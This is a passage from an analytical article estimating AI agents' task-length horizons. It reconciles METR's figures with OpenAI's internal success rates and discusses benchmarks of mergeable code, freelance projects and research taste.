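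The 16-minute figure can be checked against OpenAI's published success rates, using the type of logistic curve that METR fits to its own results. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoints of the two-to-four-hour and four-to-eight-hour groups are about 2.8 and 5.7 hours. A curve that passes through 80% at 16 minutes and 46% at 2.8 hours has a slope of about 0.45 per doubling of task length. It predicts 35% at 5.7 hours, which is what OpenAI reported, and crosses 50% at about 2.2 hours.

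The match is partly luck, because Naam raised OpenAI's figure to 16 minutes to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for faults in the agents' tools, while the 46% and 35% include no such allowance. A curve through those two percentages alone also reaches 80% at about 16 minutes, but the percentages are rounded and that point could be anywhere from 12 to 21 minutes, so Naam's figure is plausible but imprecise.

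The same calculation for March gives a rough idea of growth:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizon hardly moved. Given rounding, it could have been anywhere from 9 to 17 minutes in March, so it may not have grown at all. This agrees with Naam, who found slow growth at the 80% level from June to October. But the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6, doubling about every five months, which is somewhat slower than the 3.6 months METR reports for its own tests. The gap is therefore growing mainly at the 80% level.

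There is no earlier period to compare for Google. Its 9-minute figure also lacks the adjustment that Naam made for OpenAI, so the difference between the two figures doesn't show that Google's agents are worse.

### Where the gap comes from

OpenAI accepts that its models do worse on real tasks from employees than on METR's original suite, according to Newsroom America. People disagree about what the difference means. The chosen success level, workers' familiarity with the project, the clarity of the tasks and the scoring could each contribute to it.

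METR's 27 hours is for 50% success and Naam's 16 minutes is for 80%, which explains part of the roughly 100-fold gap between them. On OpenAI's curve, moving from one level to the other changes the horizon by a factor of about 8, so the gap would be about 12-fold if both figures were for 50% success.

Naam avoids this mistake by using 80% for both, but the nine-hour estimate still looks high. Most recent models have had 80% horizons between a tenth and a quarter as long as their 50% horizons. At those ratios, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% horizon of 2.7 to 6.8 hours, and the gap would be 10 to 25 times instead of 33.

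Familiarity with the project could explain much of the remaining difference. METR's task lengths are based on the time newcomers to a project would need, and on METR's own code newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates refer to researchers who know the code, the 2.2-hour horizon corresponds to 11 to 40 hours of a newcomer's work, a range that includes METR's 27 hours. The 16 minutes become 1.3 to 4.8 hours, which overlaps with the range of 2.7 to 6.8 hours.

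Naam allows for a factor of up to ten for this difference, which is too small to explain gaps of 33 and 41 times but might be enough if the real gap is closer to ten. The main uncertainty is whose time OpenAI's estimates describe. If the classifier estimates the time for a competent programmer who has never seen the project, familiarity explains very little of the gap. The range of 5 to 18 also comes from a very small sample.

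METR's tasks are also clearer than most requests at work. Witkin quotes METR's statement that none of them involves other agents and very few punish a single mistake. A researcher's request may leave out something that any colleague would know, or ask for something impossible. If 15% of delegated tasks failed for such reasons, whatever their length, OpenAI's figures would imply an 80% horizon of 33 minutes and a 50% horizon of 3.5 hours on the remaining tasks. This adjustment lengthens the horizons but by far too little to close the gap, which is consistent with Naam's remark that such adjustments don't change the overall conclusions.

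Other kinds of messiness may matter more. In METR's original study, each extra messy feature of a task lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. At that rate, four extra features would lower the predicted success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks from 79% to 47%, almost exactly what OpenAI observed. But the 8-point estimate comes from much older models, and nobody has counted the messy features in OpenAI's tasks.

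The last difference is how the work is scored. In METR's 2026 study, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that had passed automated tests. If half of a model's passing work at its 50% horizon were also rejected, its real success rate there would be 25%. On a curve as shallow as OpenAI's, making the tasks about five times as long would cause the same drop from 50% to 25%.

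It isn't clear how the judgments of OpenAI's classifier compare with a maintainer's. It may count a change with untidy code as a success if the researcher used it, or miss a fault found weeks later. TechRadar reports that finished-looking work can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

Multiplying modest estimates for familiarity (5), clarity (2) and scoring (5) gives 50, which is more than the whole gap, so the effects must overlap or some must be smaller than these examples suggest. The gap doesn't prove that METR measured its own tasks wrongly, but it means that a manager who treats METR's hours as hours of an experienced employee's work could overestimate what an agent can do unaided by a factor of ten or more.

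### Agents that fail often and are still useful

Agents can contribute a lot even when their unaided success rate is low. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices in October, up from $1,500 in September. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024. The median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep their coding agents for three months or, in answer to a separate question, 40% of its staff.

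These answers are hypothetical, and OpenAI's researchers don't pay list prices from their own budgets. But the preference makes sense if researchers can discard bad results with little effort. By mid-October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once.

Naam cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's internal index of model capability rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. METR judged that AI-assisted research probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that increased spending and other inputs could explain much of it, but they did not determine how much was due to AI. Whatever the share, the effect of agents on a laboratory's progress depends on how people use them, which cannot be measured by the success rates of agents working without human help.

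### Work that someone would accept

A more direct test of usefulness is whether the person who needed the work would accept it. In 2025 METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. It passed the automated tests 38% of the time, but METR's reviewers found none of its changes ready to merge when they considered everything a maintainer would care about, such as documentation and test coverage. The 2026 study, which found a rejection rate of about half, used different tasks and reviewers, so the two results can't be used to calculate a rate of improvement.

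FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark that the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades AI-written changes on whether the project's maintainer would merge them. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest result in the comparison that Anthropic published in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

That score of 49 should be judged against what good human programmers would score, which may be well below 100. Maintainers in METR's 2026 study accepted only 68% of the human-written fixes, and people would do about as well on FrontierCode if its standard is similar. The benchmark is still demanding, since the best score on the older SWE-bench Pro had passed 80% by July.

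*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) extends the comparison beyond software by testing agents on projects that freelancers had been paid to do. An agent's score is the share of projects on which judges consider its work at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

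This is probably the best evidence that the gains on benchmarks carry over to paid work. The projects existed before they were used as a test, and the agent's work is compared with a person's finished product. The result also fits the idea that familiarity with a business matters. A freelancer usually starts without inside knowledge of the client's business, so an agent is at less of a disadvantage than it would be compared with a long-standing employee.

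Two equally skilled professionals would each match or beat the other at least half the time, so 41.3% is closer to professional level than it may seem. But an agent with that average may do as well as a professional on one type of project and produce nothing usable on another, as OpenAI's range from 25% to 79% suggests. The index doesn't include the cost of inspecting every project to find the failures.

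### Judgment without quick feedback

It may take months to find out whether a research question was a good choice, whereas code runs or crashes within seconds and a freelance client knows what a finished product should look like. Models also get much less practice at such decisions in training, because no program can check them.

METR added tasks of this kind in November 2026. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America, summarizing *MIT Technology Review*, reports that they considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

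However, the models have improved at designing evaluations. A year earlier their designs were "clearly below the bar", and Opus 5.5 now reaches "borderline above the bar". These ratings are hard to reconcile with the report that no design was useful, unless the bar is lower than usefulness to METR's own staff. Kinniment and colleagues also found improvement on hard-to-score tasks, while on coding and optimization tasks the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects trends on hard-to-score tasks to remain difficult to establish. The scores depend on a few experts' opinions, and human working time doesn't provide a common scale for good and bad ideas.

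*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) seems to show the opposite. It tests whether a model can choose informative experiments in eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designs the experiments and draws conclusions, while a fixed coding agent carries them out, so a model gains nothing from being a better programmer. For the same progress, Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computing power as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts. Models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, models would have matched the best human attempts three to four months before Opus 5.5.

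The two results are compatible because the tasks give different feedback. In TasteVal, someone else has already set the problem, and each experiment returns a result the model can use to choose the next one. A person designing an evaluation has to decide what is worth measuring, and no experiment scores that decision. Opus 5.5 may well be better than most experts at searching for an answer but still mediocre at choosing the question. Eight tasks are also too few to represent AI research, and the recruited experts may have been less familiar with the problems than people who work on them every day.

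OpenAI's research shows a similar division. High-level planning made up very little of what agents wrote for its researchers up to August. Staff told the company that agents lack research taste and produce what some called "AI slop", which needs close review before anyone uses more computing power on it.

OpenAI also asked its researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models came from. They credited people with every central idea they named for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, although models helped implement those ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, pretraining researchers said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said the main idea was their own but began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still attributed all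 their ideas to people. These are recollections from a small number of staff, and it is hard to divide credit for an idea that emerges in conversation.
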